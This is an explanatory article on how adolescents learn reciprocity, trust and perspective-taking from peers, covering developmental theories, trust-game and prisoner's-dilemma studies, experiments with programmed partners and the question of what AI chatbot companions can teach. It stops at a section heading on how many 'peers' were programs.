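# Adolescents, reciprocity and conversational AI

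## How adolescents learn reciprocity, trust and perspective-taking from their peers

Reciprocity is the practice of returning benefit for benefit or harm for harm, and the norm that people should do so. Developmental psychologists have long argued that children and teenagers learn much of it from one another, by swapping favours, falling out, making up and discovering who keeps promises. Parents and teachers can explain fairness, but a classmate can respond to unfair treatment by refusing to play. Since the early 2020s, many teenagers have also talked with chatbots, which can respond like a friend. It is not yet known whether this builds the same habits, weakens them or makes little difference, and the question is hard to approach without some idea of what human peers teach and how.

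### Favours, secrets and other people's points of view

When a student lends a classmate chemistry notes in March and borrows the classmate's history notes in April, the two are taking part in direct reciprocity, in which each person bases their next move on how the other has treated them. *The specificity of reciprocity* (Vaish, Hepach and Tomasello, 2018) describes it as an exchange of favours over repeated meetings, in which two people take turns making a sacrifice and receiving a benefit. People can also reciprocate harm. A girl whose friend leaves her out of a birthday party may leave the friend out of the next one, but if she learns that the invitation went to her old phone number, she may well let the matter drop. Psychologists call this intention-based reciprocity, which means responding to what the other person meant to do and not only to the outcome.

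Trust is the willingness to depend on someone who could let you down. A boy who tells a friend that he is failing maths trusts the friend not to tell the rest of the school. People need some trust to do the first favour, and a returned favour gives them a reason to trust more. Economists study trust and reciprocity together in the trust game, where one player gives money to another, the experimenter multiplies the amount, and the second player decides how much to return.

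Perspective-taking means working out what another person sees, knows, wants or feels, and using that knowledge. A teenager does this when she texts before ringing a friend whose grandmother has just died. Van den Bos (2011) points out in *The neurocognitive development of social decision-making* that people also use this skill to lie and cheat, and that it correlates positively but modestly with helpful behaviour in adolescence.

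Friends do not always keep track of who owes whom. In a strict exchange, help creates a debt to be repaid. Mills and Clark, in *Viewing Close Romantic Relationships as Communal Relationships*, describe relationships in which people give a benefit because the other person needs it, or to show concern. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Communal and Exchange Relationships* (2016) adds that partners in such relationships help without explicitly tracking what they give or expect back. Mills and Clark were writing about couples, but the idea also fits close friends at school. Bagwell and Schmidt (2011), in *Friendships in Childhood and Adolescence*, describe Amy, a high-school student whose parents are going through a messy divorce, and her friend Mary, who supports her without asking for repayment. Amy eats with Mary's family, sleeps over on many weekends, and tells Mary worries that she shares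 with nobody else.

Laursen and Hartup (2002), in *The Origins of Reciprocity and Social Exchange in Friendships*, argue that friendships begin in early childhood as equal exchange and become, in adolescence, communal relationships that respond to need. Teenagers may still care whether a friend gives anything back. Hartup (1999), in *Friendships and adaptation across life span*, reports that reciprocity always comes up when researchers ask people what a friendship is. Bagwell and Schmidt explain how Hartup reconciles the two observations. The expectation of give and take is the "deep structure" of friendship and hardly changes over a lifetime, while the things friends do for each other change a good deal, from sharing toys to sharing confidences. A teenager who helps a friend may not need help in return until a year later.

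### Piaget, Sullivan and Youniss on dealings between equals

In *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget concluded from questioning children about marbles, lies and punishments that they hold two moralities. One comes from adults. A small child looks up to the parent in a way that the parent does not return, which Piaget calls unilateral respect, and so being good means obeying. The other comes from cooperation between equals, who respect each other and have to keep comparing their own point of view with someone else's. Only this mutual respect, he argued, makes a child want from within to treat others as the child would wish to be treated. In Piaget's view, adults can hand down rules but not a sense of justice, because that needs "free consent".

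Piaget traced the change through three rough periods. Up to the age of seven or eight, children think whatever an adult commands is just. Between about eight and eleven, they put equality above authority. From eleven or twelve, they begin to make allowances, for instance by favouring younger players, and so move from identical treatment to fair treatment. Their opinions on hitting back show the shift. Six- and seven-year-olds call it naughty, although Piaget remarks that they do it all the time, while ten-year-olds think it is fair. Some children later notice that exact repayment leads nowhere. One boy of ten preferred forgiveness because "there is no end" to revenge. Piaget's explanation is that forgiveness grows out of tit-for-tat. Children first simply practise reciprocity, and once they are used to it, they come to value conduct that both sides could keep up indefinitely.

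The American psychiatrist Harry Stack Sullivan saw a single friendship as the turning point. In his 1953 theory, as described by Bagwell and Schmidt, children who start school learn to compete, cooperate and compromise, and to fear ostracism. Between about eight and a half and ten, a child finds a "chum" and develops "a real sensitivity to what matters to another person". The child still thinks about how to get something out of a playmate, but now also considers what would make the chum happy or support the chum's feeling of being worth something. By confiding in each other, the two also learn that somebody values them. Sullivan thought that such a friendship could repair earlier damage, including loneliness and even malevolence, but Bagwell and Schmidt note that he gave no specific hypotheses about how.

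The American psychologist James Youniss combined the two theories in his 1980 book *Parents and Peers in Social Development*. He drew on studies in which children described their dealings with adults and with friends, including kindness, unkindness, offences and how they repaired the relationship afterwards. He argued that adults give children a sense of order and authority, while peers teach them sensitivity and cooperation.

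*Reflections on Piaget's sociological studies* (Furth and Youniss, 2000) gives the clearest account of the mechanism. Friends have equal power, so neither can impose a decision on the other. If two friends want to see different films and both insist, neither has company for the evening. They can resolve the dispute only by adjusting to each other. When one friend hurts the other, the injured friend holds back from retaliating so that they can start doing each other good turns again. Both friends share whatever understanding they reach because they created it together.

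Furth and Youniss contrast this with a boy who wants to wear his favourite dirty clothes on the first day of kindergarten. He will put on a shirt and tie instead, but he cannot see why his parents care, and they do not make it clear to him. The problem comes from the one-sided exchange as much as from his age, since a new professor who lectures over the students' heads has the same problem. Piaget, too, acknowledged that an adult who practises reciprocity with a child has an enormous influence. If the form of the exchange matters more than who the partner is, then peers are the most common teachers of reciprocity but perhaps not the only possible ones.

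Youniss told Arnett (2000), in *SRCD Oral History Interview*, that a child goes through the same fundamental process when exploring an object as when dealing with a friend, in which the child and the object or friend act on each other. Furth and Youniss compare a peer to a ball that rolls off the table when the child expected it to stay still. But they also stress that other people, unlike a ball, have independent intentions and resist because of them.

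In Sullivan's account, children have a chum by about age ten, and Piaget's last period begins at eleven or twelve, so both theories cover the years before adolescence more than adolescence itself. Youniss and Miranda Yates later observed Black teenagers from an American city who worked in a soup kitchen for homeless people as part of a religion class. Over the school year, many of the students gave up their stereotypes. One said that a homeless person was just like the student's own father and wanted a hot shower and a big breakfast. Furth and Youniss interpret this as the development of what Piaget called mutual respect. They may be right, although the class was explicitly about social justice, which probably contributed to the change. The people they served were also not the students' peers, which again suggests that respect can grow outside friendships between equals.

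### Selman's levels of perspective-taking

Mutual adjustment requires each partner to understand what the other wants. The American psychologist Robert Selman studied how children develop the capacity to coordinate points of view and negotiate with others (Russell Sage Foundation, 2024). In his best-known method, he told children about Holly, who has promised her father not to climb trees but then finds a friend's cat stuck in one, and asked whether her father should punish her if she climbs. He used the children's answers to derive five levels of perspective-taking. Seneca Learning's *Selman's Five Levels of Perspective Taking* summarises the levels, and Brodie (2025) gives approximate ages for each.

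| Selman's level | Approximate ages | How a child at this level might reason about Holly |
|---|---|---|
| Undifferentiated and egocentric | 3 to 6 | I like cats, so her father will be pleased |
| Differentiated and subjective | 4 to 9 | He will be angry, because he does not know about the cat |
| Second-person and reciprocal | 7 to 12 | Holly knows that he will understand why she did it |
| Third-person and mutual | 10 to 15 | An onlooker could see both Holly's side and her father's |
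| Societal | 12 and over | People in general must weigh promises against the care of animals |

The middle level matters most for reciprocity. A child who reaches it understands that the other person is also thinking about them, so the child can tell a deliberate favour from a lucky accident and guess how the other person will see a refusal. At the next level, a teenager can see a quarrel as a third friend would.

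Selman studied the structure of children's reasoning. Newman (1986), in *The Role of Mutual Knowledge in the Development of Perspective Taking*, contrasts that approach with research that measures how well children can describe another person's emotions, intentions or knowledge. A teenager may describe a friend's feelings accurately and still be unable to reconcile them with her own wishes in a plan that suits them both.

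### What later work has questioned

The weakest part of these theories is the timetable. Piaget warned that his two moralities do not form definite stages, and the ages in Selman's scheme overlap, so an eight-year-old could be at either of two levels. Experiments have since found some of the abilities at much younger ages. Vaish and colleagues had 80 German three-year-olds play a game with two hand puppets, using pieces that could run out. In one condition, the child ran out and a puppet with eight pieces left gave the child four. In others, the child got the same number from that puppet by accident, or watched the pieces go to the second puppet. When the first puppet later ran short, the children gave most generously if it had deliberately helped them.

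Part of this finding fits Piaget's view that children practise reciprocity before they can reason about it. The finding is harder to reconcile with his view that young children attend to outcomes far more than to intentions. The experiment also bears on machines, because the children's partner was a puppet. The experimenters treated puppets and child alike so that the child would see them as equals. At three, at least, children can respond to a pretend partner with real generosity.

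Van den Bos, who puts adolescence at roughly ages 10 to 22, notes that children pass the most basic tests of understanding other minds at about four but keep getting better at taking another person's perspective until late adolescence.

A more serious difficulty is cultural. Bagwell and Schmidt point out that studies from the United States, Canada and Western Europe dominate psychological research on friendship. Western researchers assume that people choose their friends and can drop them, but anthropologists have described societies in which kinship or ceremony fixes who may be friends and how friends must behave. According to Furth and Youniss, when critics complained that Piaget neglected individual and cultural differences, he replied that he was interested only in what is most universal in people. His reply does not show that friendship as Genevan or American children know it is universal.

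The distinction between parents and peers has also become less sharp. The meta-analysis *The future is present in the past* still describes peer relationships as voluntary, egalitarian and temporary, and the bond with parents as involuntary and hierarchical, but it starts from evidence that parents continue to shape their children's other relationships through adolescence. Peers are also not always equal or kind. Bagwell and Schmidt describe cliques with dominance hierarchies, and cite a study in which children liked by few classmates had friendships with more conflict and betrayal and less help. Any comparison between chatbots and peers should consider the peer relationships teenagers actually have, including those of teenagers with very few good ones.

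### Five features of exchange between peers

If peers do teach reciprocity, five features of dealing with them may explain how. The following list is a synthesis that none of these theorists drew up in this form, and no experiment described so far has separated the features to see which matter.

1. Equal standing. Neither side can simply give orders, so both have to persuade, trade or give way. This is the centre of Piaget's and Youniss's accounts.

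2. Giving that costs the giver something. A friend who spends an evening helping with an essay has lost the evening, and the loss is part of how the other knows that the help was meant. The puppet that shared gave up half of its remaining pieces. Still, Vaish and colleagues varied the puppet's intention and not the size of its sacrifice, so the evidence for cost as such is indirect.

3. A partner with needs of its own. Sullivan's chum has a sense of worth to support, and Laursen and Hartup's communal friendship has nothing to respond to unless both friends sometimes need help. A person who only ever receives gets no practice in noticing.

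4. Freedom to leave. A friend can walk away, and a group of children can turn a cheat out of the game, as Piaget's marble players did. Staying therefore means something. In societies that fix friendships by kinship or ritual this feature is weaker, and its importance may be partly Western.

5. A reputation that outlasts the encounter. Classmates talk, and they remember. In one study that Bagwell and Schmidt cite, popular children were more likely than others to have a friend six months later, whereas having a friend did not predict later popularity. What the group thinks of someone seems to open or close the way to later exchanges.

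Several of these features cause friction, because an equal who has needs and other options will sometimes say no. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026), a synthesis of research and expert consultations, explains why that friction might be useful. When a teenager expects a joke to go down well and it hurts a friend instead, the teenager is prompted to revise an assumption and act differently next time. Disagreement, embarrassment and rejection are unpleasant, but on this view they give teenagers information that steady approval would not.

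A chatbot is software that converses in ordinary language, today usually by means of a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to produce fitting replies. An AI companion is a chatbot that a company designs, or a user adopts, for an ongoing social relationship. As Neugnot-Cerioli observes, a general chatbot can become a companion in private, and about two-thirds of American teenagers already use chatbots of some kind. Neither kind of software is the user's equal, since both exist to take requests, though a companion can imitate the tone of a friend of the same age. Neither makes sacrifices for the user. An ordinary chatbot seldom presents needs of its own, but a companion may imitate them by saying that it is lonely or missed the user. The user can leave at any moment, while the software is by default always available and usually agreeable. A chatbot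 with a memory can bring up last week's conversation, which imitates one part of reputation, but it is not part of the user's peer group. Neugnot-Cerioli describes such interaction as social in feel but "devoid of reciprocity". The software does give up nothing, but the teenager may still learn something, because a person can practise an apology on a partner that was never hurt. Piaget, Sullivan and Youniss built their theories around partners who could be hurt, and had no occasion to test whether an imitation would be enough.

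## How teenagers repay cooperation in economic games

To find out whether chatbots change how teenagers reciprocate, researchers need to measure how teenagers reciprocate with other people. Krabbendam, Sijtsma and colleagues (2024) point out in their review, *Trust in adolescence*, that people's stated beliefs about trust predict their behaviour only weakly, so asking teenagers is not enough. Many researchers therefore have them play games for small amounts of money, in which each favour costs the giver a known sum.

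### The trust game and the prisoner's dilemma

In the trust game, the first player might start with 10 euros and send 4 to the second player. The experimenter triples the 4 euros to 12, and the second player decides how much to give back. If the second player returns 6, the first finishes with 12 euros and the second with 6, so both have gained. If the second player returns nothing, the first finishes with 6 and has lost 4. Researchers treat the amount sent as a measure of trust and the amount returned as a measure of reciprocity.

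For younger players, researchers often reduce each decision to two options. Van de Groep, Meuwese and colleagues (2018), in *Developmental Changes and Individual Differences in Trust and Reciprocity in Adolescence*, gave the first player choices such as ending the game with four coins each or letting the second player decide. If the first player handed over the decision, the eight coins became 16, and the second player could either split them equally or keep 15 and leave one. Splitting them equally costs the second player seven coins and brings nothing back if the first player is a stranger who will never be able to return the favour.

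In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or to defect, which means trying to gain at the other's expense. *The self-interest of adolescents overrules cooperation in social dilemmas* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used the following payoffs, in tokens.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 4 for each | 0 for the player, 6 for the partner |
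| Player defects | 6 for the player, 0 for the partner | 2 for each |

A player earns two more tokens by defecting, whatever the partner does: six instead of four if the partner cooperates, and two instead of nothing if the partner defects. Economists therefore call defection the dominant strategy. But if both players defect, they get two tokens each, when they could have had four each by cooperating. Playing repeated rounds with the same partner can solve this problem because it makes direct reciprocity possible, and a player who defects now may earn less later if the partner defects in return.

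### A partner who usually cooperated

Wu and colleagues recruited 127 adolescents from a high school and 134 adults through a university forum, all in or near Beijing. The adolescents were 14 to 17 years old, most of them close to 16, and the adults were 18 to 30. In each of 120 rounds, participants chose between a triangle and a square. One shape stood for cooperation and the other for defection, although the instructions avoided both words. Participants did not know how many rounds there would be. The researchers paid out a randomly chosen tenth of the rounds at one yuan per token.

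Participants believed they were playing with another person in the laboratory, but a computer program made the partner's moves. In one half of the game, the program cooperated in 78% of rounds. In the other half, it cooperated 20% of the time for 20 rounds, then 80%, then 20% again. Some participants played the steady half first, and others started with the changing half.

The adolescents cooperated less than the adults overall, and the gap was clearest after the partner had just cooperated. Adults also cooperated somewhat more when the partner had cooperated three times in a row than when the partner had cooperated once, while the adolescents did not. When the partner kept defecting, both groups cooperated less. The teenagers therefore rewarded good treatment less than the adults did, but appeared to respond to bad treatment in much the same way. After a defection, the adolescents still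 cooperated a little less than the adults, and although this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.064), the data are too weak to show that the groups behaved alike.

Every 15 rounds, Wu and colleagues asked participants to rate their partner's cooperativeness from 0 to 9. The teenagers' ratings were very similar to the other group's, so they could tell that they had a cooperative partner, but they still repaid that partner less. This counts against a common explanation for such results, that teenagers are still poor at reading other people and so underestimate how willing a partner is to cooperate.

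### The value of a returned favour

Wu and colleagues fitted a series of mathematical models to each person's choices in order to separate what players expected from what they wanted. The best-fitting model has a learning rule and a reward term.

The learning rule describes how expectations change. Let p be the player's estimate of the probability that the partner will cooperate. After each round, the estimate moves towards what the partner has just done:

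new p = old p + α × (outcome − old p)

The outcome is 1 if the partner cooperated and 0 if the partner defected. The difference in brackets is the player's error, and the learning rate, α, is the fraction of that error the player corrects. If a player starts at p = 0.5 with a learning rate of 0.4, p rises to 0.7 when the partner cooperates and falls to 0.42 if the partner then defects. In the best-fitting model, each player has two learning rates, one for pleasant surprises and one for unpleasant ones.

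Wu and colleagues describe the age difference in these rates inconsistently. In the main analysis, they report that adolescents adjusted their expectations more than adults did after a pleasant surprise and less after an unpleasant one, but in the caption to a re-analysis they report the reverse. The inconsistency does not change their main conclusion, because the expectations the learning rule produced did not differ significantly between the groups.

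The reward term concerns what cooperation is worth to the player. In tokens alone, a player who cooperates can expect 4p, since the payoff is four if the partner cooperates and nothing otherwise. A player who defects can expect 6p + 2(1 − p), which simplifies to 4p + 2. Defection always wins by two tokens. But people do cooperate in this game, so the model includes a bonus, ω, for the satisfaction of cooperating with someone who cooperates too. Because the player gets the bonus only if the partner does cooperate, the model multiplies it by p:

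value of cooperating = p × (4 + ω)

value of defecting = 4p + 2

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves pω − 2, so cooperation is the more attractive choice in a single round only when pω is greater than 2. Wu and colleagues call pω the intrinsic reward for reciprocity. If the player expects the partner to cooperate 78% of the time, ω has to exceed 2 ÷ 0.78, or about 2.6 tokens. If the player expects only 20% cooperation, ω has to exceed 10.

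The model turns the difference in value into a probability of cooperating, so players do not switch abruptly at the threshold. Another parameter, β, sets how consistently a player chooses the better option. For example, with β = 1 and p = 0.78, a player with ω = 2 would cooperate in about 39% of rounds, and a player with ω = 3 in about 58%. A small difference in how much people enjoy mutual cooperation can thus produce a visible difference in how often they cooperate.

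Adolescents had a lower ω, the bonus value a player places on mutual cooperation, than adults did. ω rose with age, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.20). When Wu and colleagues varied one quantity at a time in simulations, lowering ω best reproduced the gap between the groups. Adolescents still valued mutual cooperation, since ω was above zero in both groups. But p × ω stayed below 2 in most rounds, so even adults usually had more to gain from defecting after counting the bonus.

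### The objection that the game rewards defection

The journal eLife publishes its reviewers' reports alongside the article, and one reviewer raised an obvious difficulty. Defection is the dominant strategy, so teenagers who defect may simply be playing the game well. Their choices need not reveal that they care less about reciprocity than adults do. (The reviewer and the researchers both call the game zero-sum, which it is not. The pair earns eight tokens if both cooperate and only four if both defect.)

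Wu and colleagues replied that they had also tested a model in which players care about their own payoff and about inequality between the two players, and that the model with the cooperation bonus did better. This answer is rather weak, because the bonus model already includes players who care only about tokens, as players whose ω is zero. Another problem is that the model measures ω in tokens, so ω depends on how much a player values money as well as on how much they enjoy cooperating. If a yuan matters more to a school pupil than to a university student, the same pleasure will give the pupil a smaller ω. The pupil's choices will also follow the payoffs more strictly, which means a higher β. The adolescents did have a somewhat higher β. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups may differ in financial independence, but they did not measure it.

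Wu and colleagues' other reply is more persuasive. If teenagers were merely following the dominant strategy, they should have cooperated less than adults in every kind of round, but the difference appeared mainly after the partner had cooperated. A strategic explanation could also explain this pattern, however. The partner was a program that kept to its schedule whatever the participant did, so it never retaliated. Against a partner who cooperates 78% of the time regardless, constant defection earns 5.12 tokens a round and constant cooperation earns 3.12. People who fear that defecting will end their partner's cooperation have a reason to cooperate until the partner defects. If more teenagers than adults noticed that this partner would not retaliate, the two groups would have differed mainly after the partner cooperated, as they did in the study.

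The same reviewer doubted that the experiment had ruled out immature perspective-taking, since a player can predict a partner's next move without considering the partner's thoughts. In response, Wu and colleagues narrowed their claim to say only that adolescents were no worse at predicting cooperation. They also accept that firmer conclusions about what teenagers prefer will require games with other payoffs.

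### Why trust games give different answers

Other researchers have looked for age trends within adolescence, mostly with the trust game, and their results conflict. Van de Groep and colleagues tested 496 pupils aged 12 to 18 at a secondary school near The Hague. Each pupil made eight decisions as first player and then eight as second player, supposedly with a different anonymous pupil of the same age each time. First players trusted in 57% of decisions, and this hardly changed with age. Second players repaid trust in 73% of decisions. Older pupils did so less often, though age accounted for only about 4% of the variation. Older pupils also scored lower on a questionnaire about wanting to comfort others, for example by cheering up a sad friend, and this statistically explained a small part of the decline.

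In *Adolescents' trust and reciprocity toward friends, unknown peers, and community members* (2023), 196 adolescents aged 11 to 20 played a trust game. They gave back most to friends, less to a member of their community and least to peers they did not know, and reciprocity rose with age. Güroğlu, van den Bos and Crone (2014), in *Sharing and giving across adolescence*, found no change with age in trust or reciprocity when they looked at each kind of partner separately. Even the nine-year-olds trusted friends and repaid them. However, van de Groep and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that reciprocity towards anonymous peers falls with age.

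The partner is probably part of the explanation. Van de Groep and colleagues suggest that teenagers move from repaying everybody to repaying selectively, depending on who the other person is and what they have risked. A 17-year-old who keeps the coins a stranger sent may still be generous to a friend, so an experiment that pairs teenagers only with strangers would show a decline. This idea fits theories of friendship from Sullivan onwards, in which children learn to care about one particular person. If it is correct, teenagers should repay friends more as they get older, and strangers the same or less. An overall rise in repayment, like the one in the 2023 experiment, is not enough to show whether this happens.

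The games also differ in their rules. Van de Groep and colleagues list the number of rounds, whether players learn what the other did, whether they can choose any amount or only one of two options, and whether the partner is real. The pupils in their study played single rounds with no prospect of a return, and for very little money, since one pupil per class received between one and five euros. Krabbendam and colleagues add that even calling the other player a partner or an opponent in the instructions can change behaviour.

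In *Developmental asymmetries in learning to adjust to cooperative and uncooperative environments*, Westhoff, Molleman and colleagues (2020) had 244 people aged 8 to 23 play 30 rounds of a trust game as the first player, each time with a new stranger from one of two colour-coded groups. In one group 73% of the strangers repaid trust, and in the other 27% did. The strangers' decisions were real ones the researchers had recorded earlier. A participant who withheld trust got two points. A participant who trusted got three points if the stranger repaid it and one point if not, so trusting earned more on average whenever the chance of repayment was above half. Trusting earned an average of 2.46 points with the more trustworthy group, which was more than withholding trust, and 1.54 with the other, which was less.

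Even the youngest participants learned to withhold trust from the untrustworthy group, and older ones were only slightly better at it. Learning to trust the trustworthy group was harder, and improved sharply in early to mid-adolescence. Westhoff and colleagues attribute part of this improvement to a change in players' preferences. Younger participants disliked ending up with less than the other person, which happens when a stranger abuses trust, so they took fewer chances. Children aged 8 to 11 also kept revising their expectations after every surprise, while older participants learned quickly at first and then stopped revising them after a single unexpected result.

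Trusting a trustworthy stranger made money in the Dutch game, whereas cooperating lost money in the Beijing game, where teenagers failed to warm to a cooperative partner. This difference could explain the seemingly opposite results. Teenagers who had become good at judging partners but were unwilling to give up much for a stranger would behave as the participants did in both experiments.

| Experiment | Ages | Partner | Does cooperating cost the player money? | Difference with age |
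|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 14–17 and 18–30 | One supposed stranger for 120 rounds | Yes | Adolescents cooperate less than adults |
| Van de Groep and colleagues | 12–18 | A new supposed stranger each time | Yes, when repaying trust | Repayment falls |
| *Adolescents' trust and reciprocity toward friends, unknown peers, and community members* | 11–20 | Friends, unknown peers, a community member | Yes, when repaying trust | Repayment rises |
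| Westhoff and colleagues | 8–23 | A new stranger from a known group each time | No, if the group is trustworthy | Trust in the trustworthy group rises |

The participants' ages may also matter. Wu and colleagues compared people aged about 16 with adults, while van de Groep and colleagues compared 12-year-olds with older pupils, up to age 18. Both findings could be right if reciprocity towards strangers declines during secondary school and recovers in early adulthood. To test this, researchers would need to follow the same people through both periods, using the same game each time.

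According to Krabbendam and colleagues, some experiments show that teenagers become more willing to trust a stranger initially as they get older, others show no change, and none shows a decline. In *Self-reported childhood family adversity is linked to an attenuated gain of trust*, for example, 570 people aged 14 to 25 played ten rounds of a trust game as the first player, and trust rose into young adulthood. The researchers attribute the rise mainly to a growing tolerance of social risk. Trust rose less among participants who reported a difficult family life.

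Teenagers also get better at adjusting to how a partner behaves, although studies disagree about whether they improve more with good partners or with bad ones. Sijtsma, Lee and colleagues, in *The development of adolescent trust behavior*, had the same adolescents play with a trustworthy and an untrustworthy partner in three consecutive years. According to Krabbendam and colleagues, the participants improved with the untrustworthy partner and stayed the same with the trustworthy one. Westhoff and colleagues found the reverse. Krabbendam and colleagues suspect that the results differ because researchers programme their good and bad partners differently. They also describe an experiment in which partners changed their behaviour midway. Both teenagers and young adults were slow to withdraw trust from a good partner who became mediocre, and quicker to extend it to a bad partner who improved.

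These experiments provide only limited evidence about friendship, because the trust game measures whether people expect a return on what they hand over. Krabbendam and colleagues note that a girl who tells a friend a secret expects the friend to keep it, but expects nothing in return. However, in one longitudinal study they review, young people who trusted more in the game had better relationships with their peers three years later.

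### Repaying what someone meant to do

In a trust game, the second player can respond to the money alone or also to how much the first player risked. Suppose the first player could have taken five coins for each of them, but instead lets the second player choose between ten coins each and a split that leaves the first player with four. The first player has risked one coin. In the earlier example, the first player gave up a guaranteed four coins and might have been left with one, a risk of three coins. A second player who thinks about intentions should see the bigger risk as the bigger gesture and repay it more often.

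Van den Bos tested this in a brain scanner with participants aged 12 to 22, who played as the second player against a series of supposed strangers. On average they repaid trust about half the time, with no difference between the three age groups. However, participants aged 12 to 14 did not take into account how much the first player had risked. Those aged 15 to 17 repaid more often when the risk was high, and this difference was larger among the young adults. In older participants, receiving trust also produced more activity in the left temporoparietal junction, a brain region that helps people shift between their own perspective and someone else's. People with more activity there tended to distinguish more between high and low risk.

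This comes closer to isolating the role of sacrifice than the puppet experiment with three-year-olds did, but the evidence is limited because the analysis included only 54 people, 15 of them in the middle group. Van de Groep and colleagues, with almost ten times as many participants, found much weaker signs of the same development. Their pupils repaid trust in 76% of decisions when the first player had risked three coins and in 70% to 73% otherwise. The 15-year-olds seemed to distinguish most between levels of risk, but the change with age was not statistically significant. The larger experiment also measured each person's behaviour less precisely, because pupils made only two decisions at each level of risk, while van den Bos's participants responded to 96 acts of trust.

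Researchers have studied reactions to intentions more directly with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If it is rejected, neither gets anything. In the "mini" version, the proposer has only two divisions to choose from. An offer of two coins out of ten is mean if the proposer could have offered five, but it is the kinder option if the only alternative was to offer nothing, and adults reject it less often in the second case. Güroğlu, van den Bos and colleagues (2011) used this version in *Dissociable brain networks involved in development of fairness considerations* to study how young people's reactions to deliberate and unavoidable unfairness develop. Nine-year-olds already play ultimatum games strategically, working out what the other player is likely to refuse. Between childhood and the end of adolescence,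 players give more and more weight to the choices the other person had.

Sunhae Sul, Güroğlu and two colleagues distinguished two possible motives for such decisions, a preference for equal shares and reciprocity based on the other person's intentions. They found that the balance shifts towards intentions during adolescence. Luke Chang, one of the four, said in a Dartmouth College press release that the team had not expected the shift to come so late, because much younger children can infer what other people intend.

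The experiment with three-year-olds used a very different task from the economic games, so it may make the late shift look stranger than it is. The puppet openly handed over its pieces, and the child could see that it meant to help. In an economic game, the player has to infer the other person's intention from an option that person passed up, and then decide whether the intention is worth real money. In both Dutch experiments on risk, a program supplied the first player's decisions, so the teenagers who repaid a risky act of trust were responding to an intention that no one had.

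## The same trust game with a peer and with a computer

In many of these games, teenagers were reciprocating with a computer program that they took for a person. *Social context matters* (Liu, Mark and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of playing with a program from the effect of believing that the partner is a person. In a laboratory, 67 young people played a trust game of many rounds. Their average age was 12.3, with a standard deviation of three years, so the group included children as well as teenagers. Everyone first played with a real peer. In some later games, the researchers said that the peer was still playing, but an adaptive program, which adjusts its moves to the player's, had taken over. In the other later games, they truthfully said that the partner was a computer.

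### What the program did and what the players believed

The participants sustained cooperation more with adaptive programs than with fixed ones. This makes sense whether players are thinking about fairness or coins, because an adaptive program gives them a reason to keep sharing, while a fixed one, such as the partner in the Beijing game, does not. Piaget and Youniss considered mutual adjustment central to what peers teach, and an adaptive program provides a very limited form of it.

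The label mattered more to participants who were older, or had higher IQs or better social skills. They were more prosocial towards a partner they believed was a peer than towards one they knew was a computer. Young people may therefore come to treat people and machines differently as they mature. This would fit the suggestion from the Dutch study of 496 pupils that teenagers move from repaying everybody to repaying selectively.

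*Model-Based Approach Reveals Differences in Children’s Cooperation during Social and Non-Social Exchange* (Shah, Korn and colleagues, 2019) appears to report an earlier stage of the same project. In each round, a child could keep five coins or share any number of them. The partner received four times the shared amount and either kept everything or gave half back. On the second of two visits, 25 children without autism shared in 68% of rounds when they thought they were playing with the peer and in 59% when they knew the partner was an adaptive program. These two games differed only in what the researchers had told the children.

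On the first visit, a slightly larger group shared in 61% of rounds with a fixed program, so adaptivity made no visible difference then. The later finding may come from the larger sample, or from measuring how long cooperation lasted rather than how often children shared.

Sharing in this game is also a poor measure of kindness. Each shared coin became four, and the fixed program returned half of them in 70% of rounds, so a child got back 1.4 coins on average for every coin shared. A child who cared only about coins should therefore have shared all five every time. The gap between 68% and 59% is more informative than either figure alone, but it could mean either that children were kinder to the supposed peer or that they expected more back.

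### Starting again after a break

Liu and colleagues also compared mathematical models of the participants' choices. Some were learning models like the one in the Beijing study, some were rules of direct reciprocity, and some combined the two. Direct reciprocity described the choices best. In its simplest form, tit-for-tat, the player shares if the partner gave something back last time and keeps the coins if not.

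In a trust game, once the first player keeps the coins, the second has nothing to return and so no way to make amends. A first player who followed strict tit-for-tat would therefore never send coins again. Cooperation can only resume if the first player takes the risk of sending coins without a prior sign of goodwill.

The participants took that chance more often with a supposed peer, so the winning model for those games was a more generous kind of direct reciprocity. It includes what Liu and colleagues call a forgiveness term, which represents the player's tendency to resume sharing after stopping. A modest difference in forgiveness can preserve a good deal of cooperation. If the probability of resuming were 10% in each round, a break would last ten rounds on average, and at 30% it would last a little over three.

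The tendency to resume also changes during the game as the player learns whether making up is worthwhile, through the same kind of learning that changes expectations. In an example with invented numbers, a player starts with a 30% tendency to resume and has a learning rate of 0.2. The tendency might rise to 44% if the partner reciprocates a renewed offer, or fall to 24% if the partner keeps the coins.

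The word "forgiveness" slightly overstates this finding. Shah and colleagues report that children resumed cooperation more readily with a supposed peer after the partner had defected, while Liu and colleagues describe participants resuming after they themselves had defected. Often these will be parts of one episode, in which the partner keeps the coins, the child retaliates, and the child then relents. But a child who stopped sharing for no reason and then starts again is closer to making amends than to forgiving. The two reports also differ on which models fit best. In the earlier one, learning models fitted the computer games best and tit-for-tat fitted the supposed-peer game. The readiness to resume with a peer is the safer finding because it appears in both reports.

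### Whether the order of the games could explain the result

Everyone played with the real peer before playing with any program presented as one. A pleasant first game could have made participants more generous, especially toward the supposed peer if that game came next. Tiredness or boredom could then have lowered cooperation when they played the known computer. Shah and colleagues do not report the order of the two games that differed only in their label. Unless half the participants played the known computer before the supposed peer, order could account for part of the average difference between those games. Order is a less likely explanation for why the label made more difference to older and more socially skilled participants, since boredom would probably affect the youngest most.

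The comparison between fixed and adaptive programs has a similar weakness, at least in the earlier report. Children played with the fixed program on an earlier visit, so they had more practice by the time they played with the adaptive one.

Even with a perfectly balanced order, the peer condition would have tested more than whether the partner was human. In the earlier report, the researchers matched each child with another of similar age, sex and IQ whom the child had not met before. The two had already played together by the time the program took over, so the supposed partner was a particular boy or girl who would be pleased or annoyed by the next move. A child who shares more under those conditions may be responding to a new acquaintance, or to the chance of an awkward meeting on the way out.

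### How many "peers" were programs

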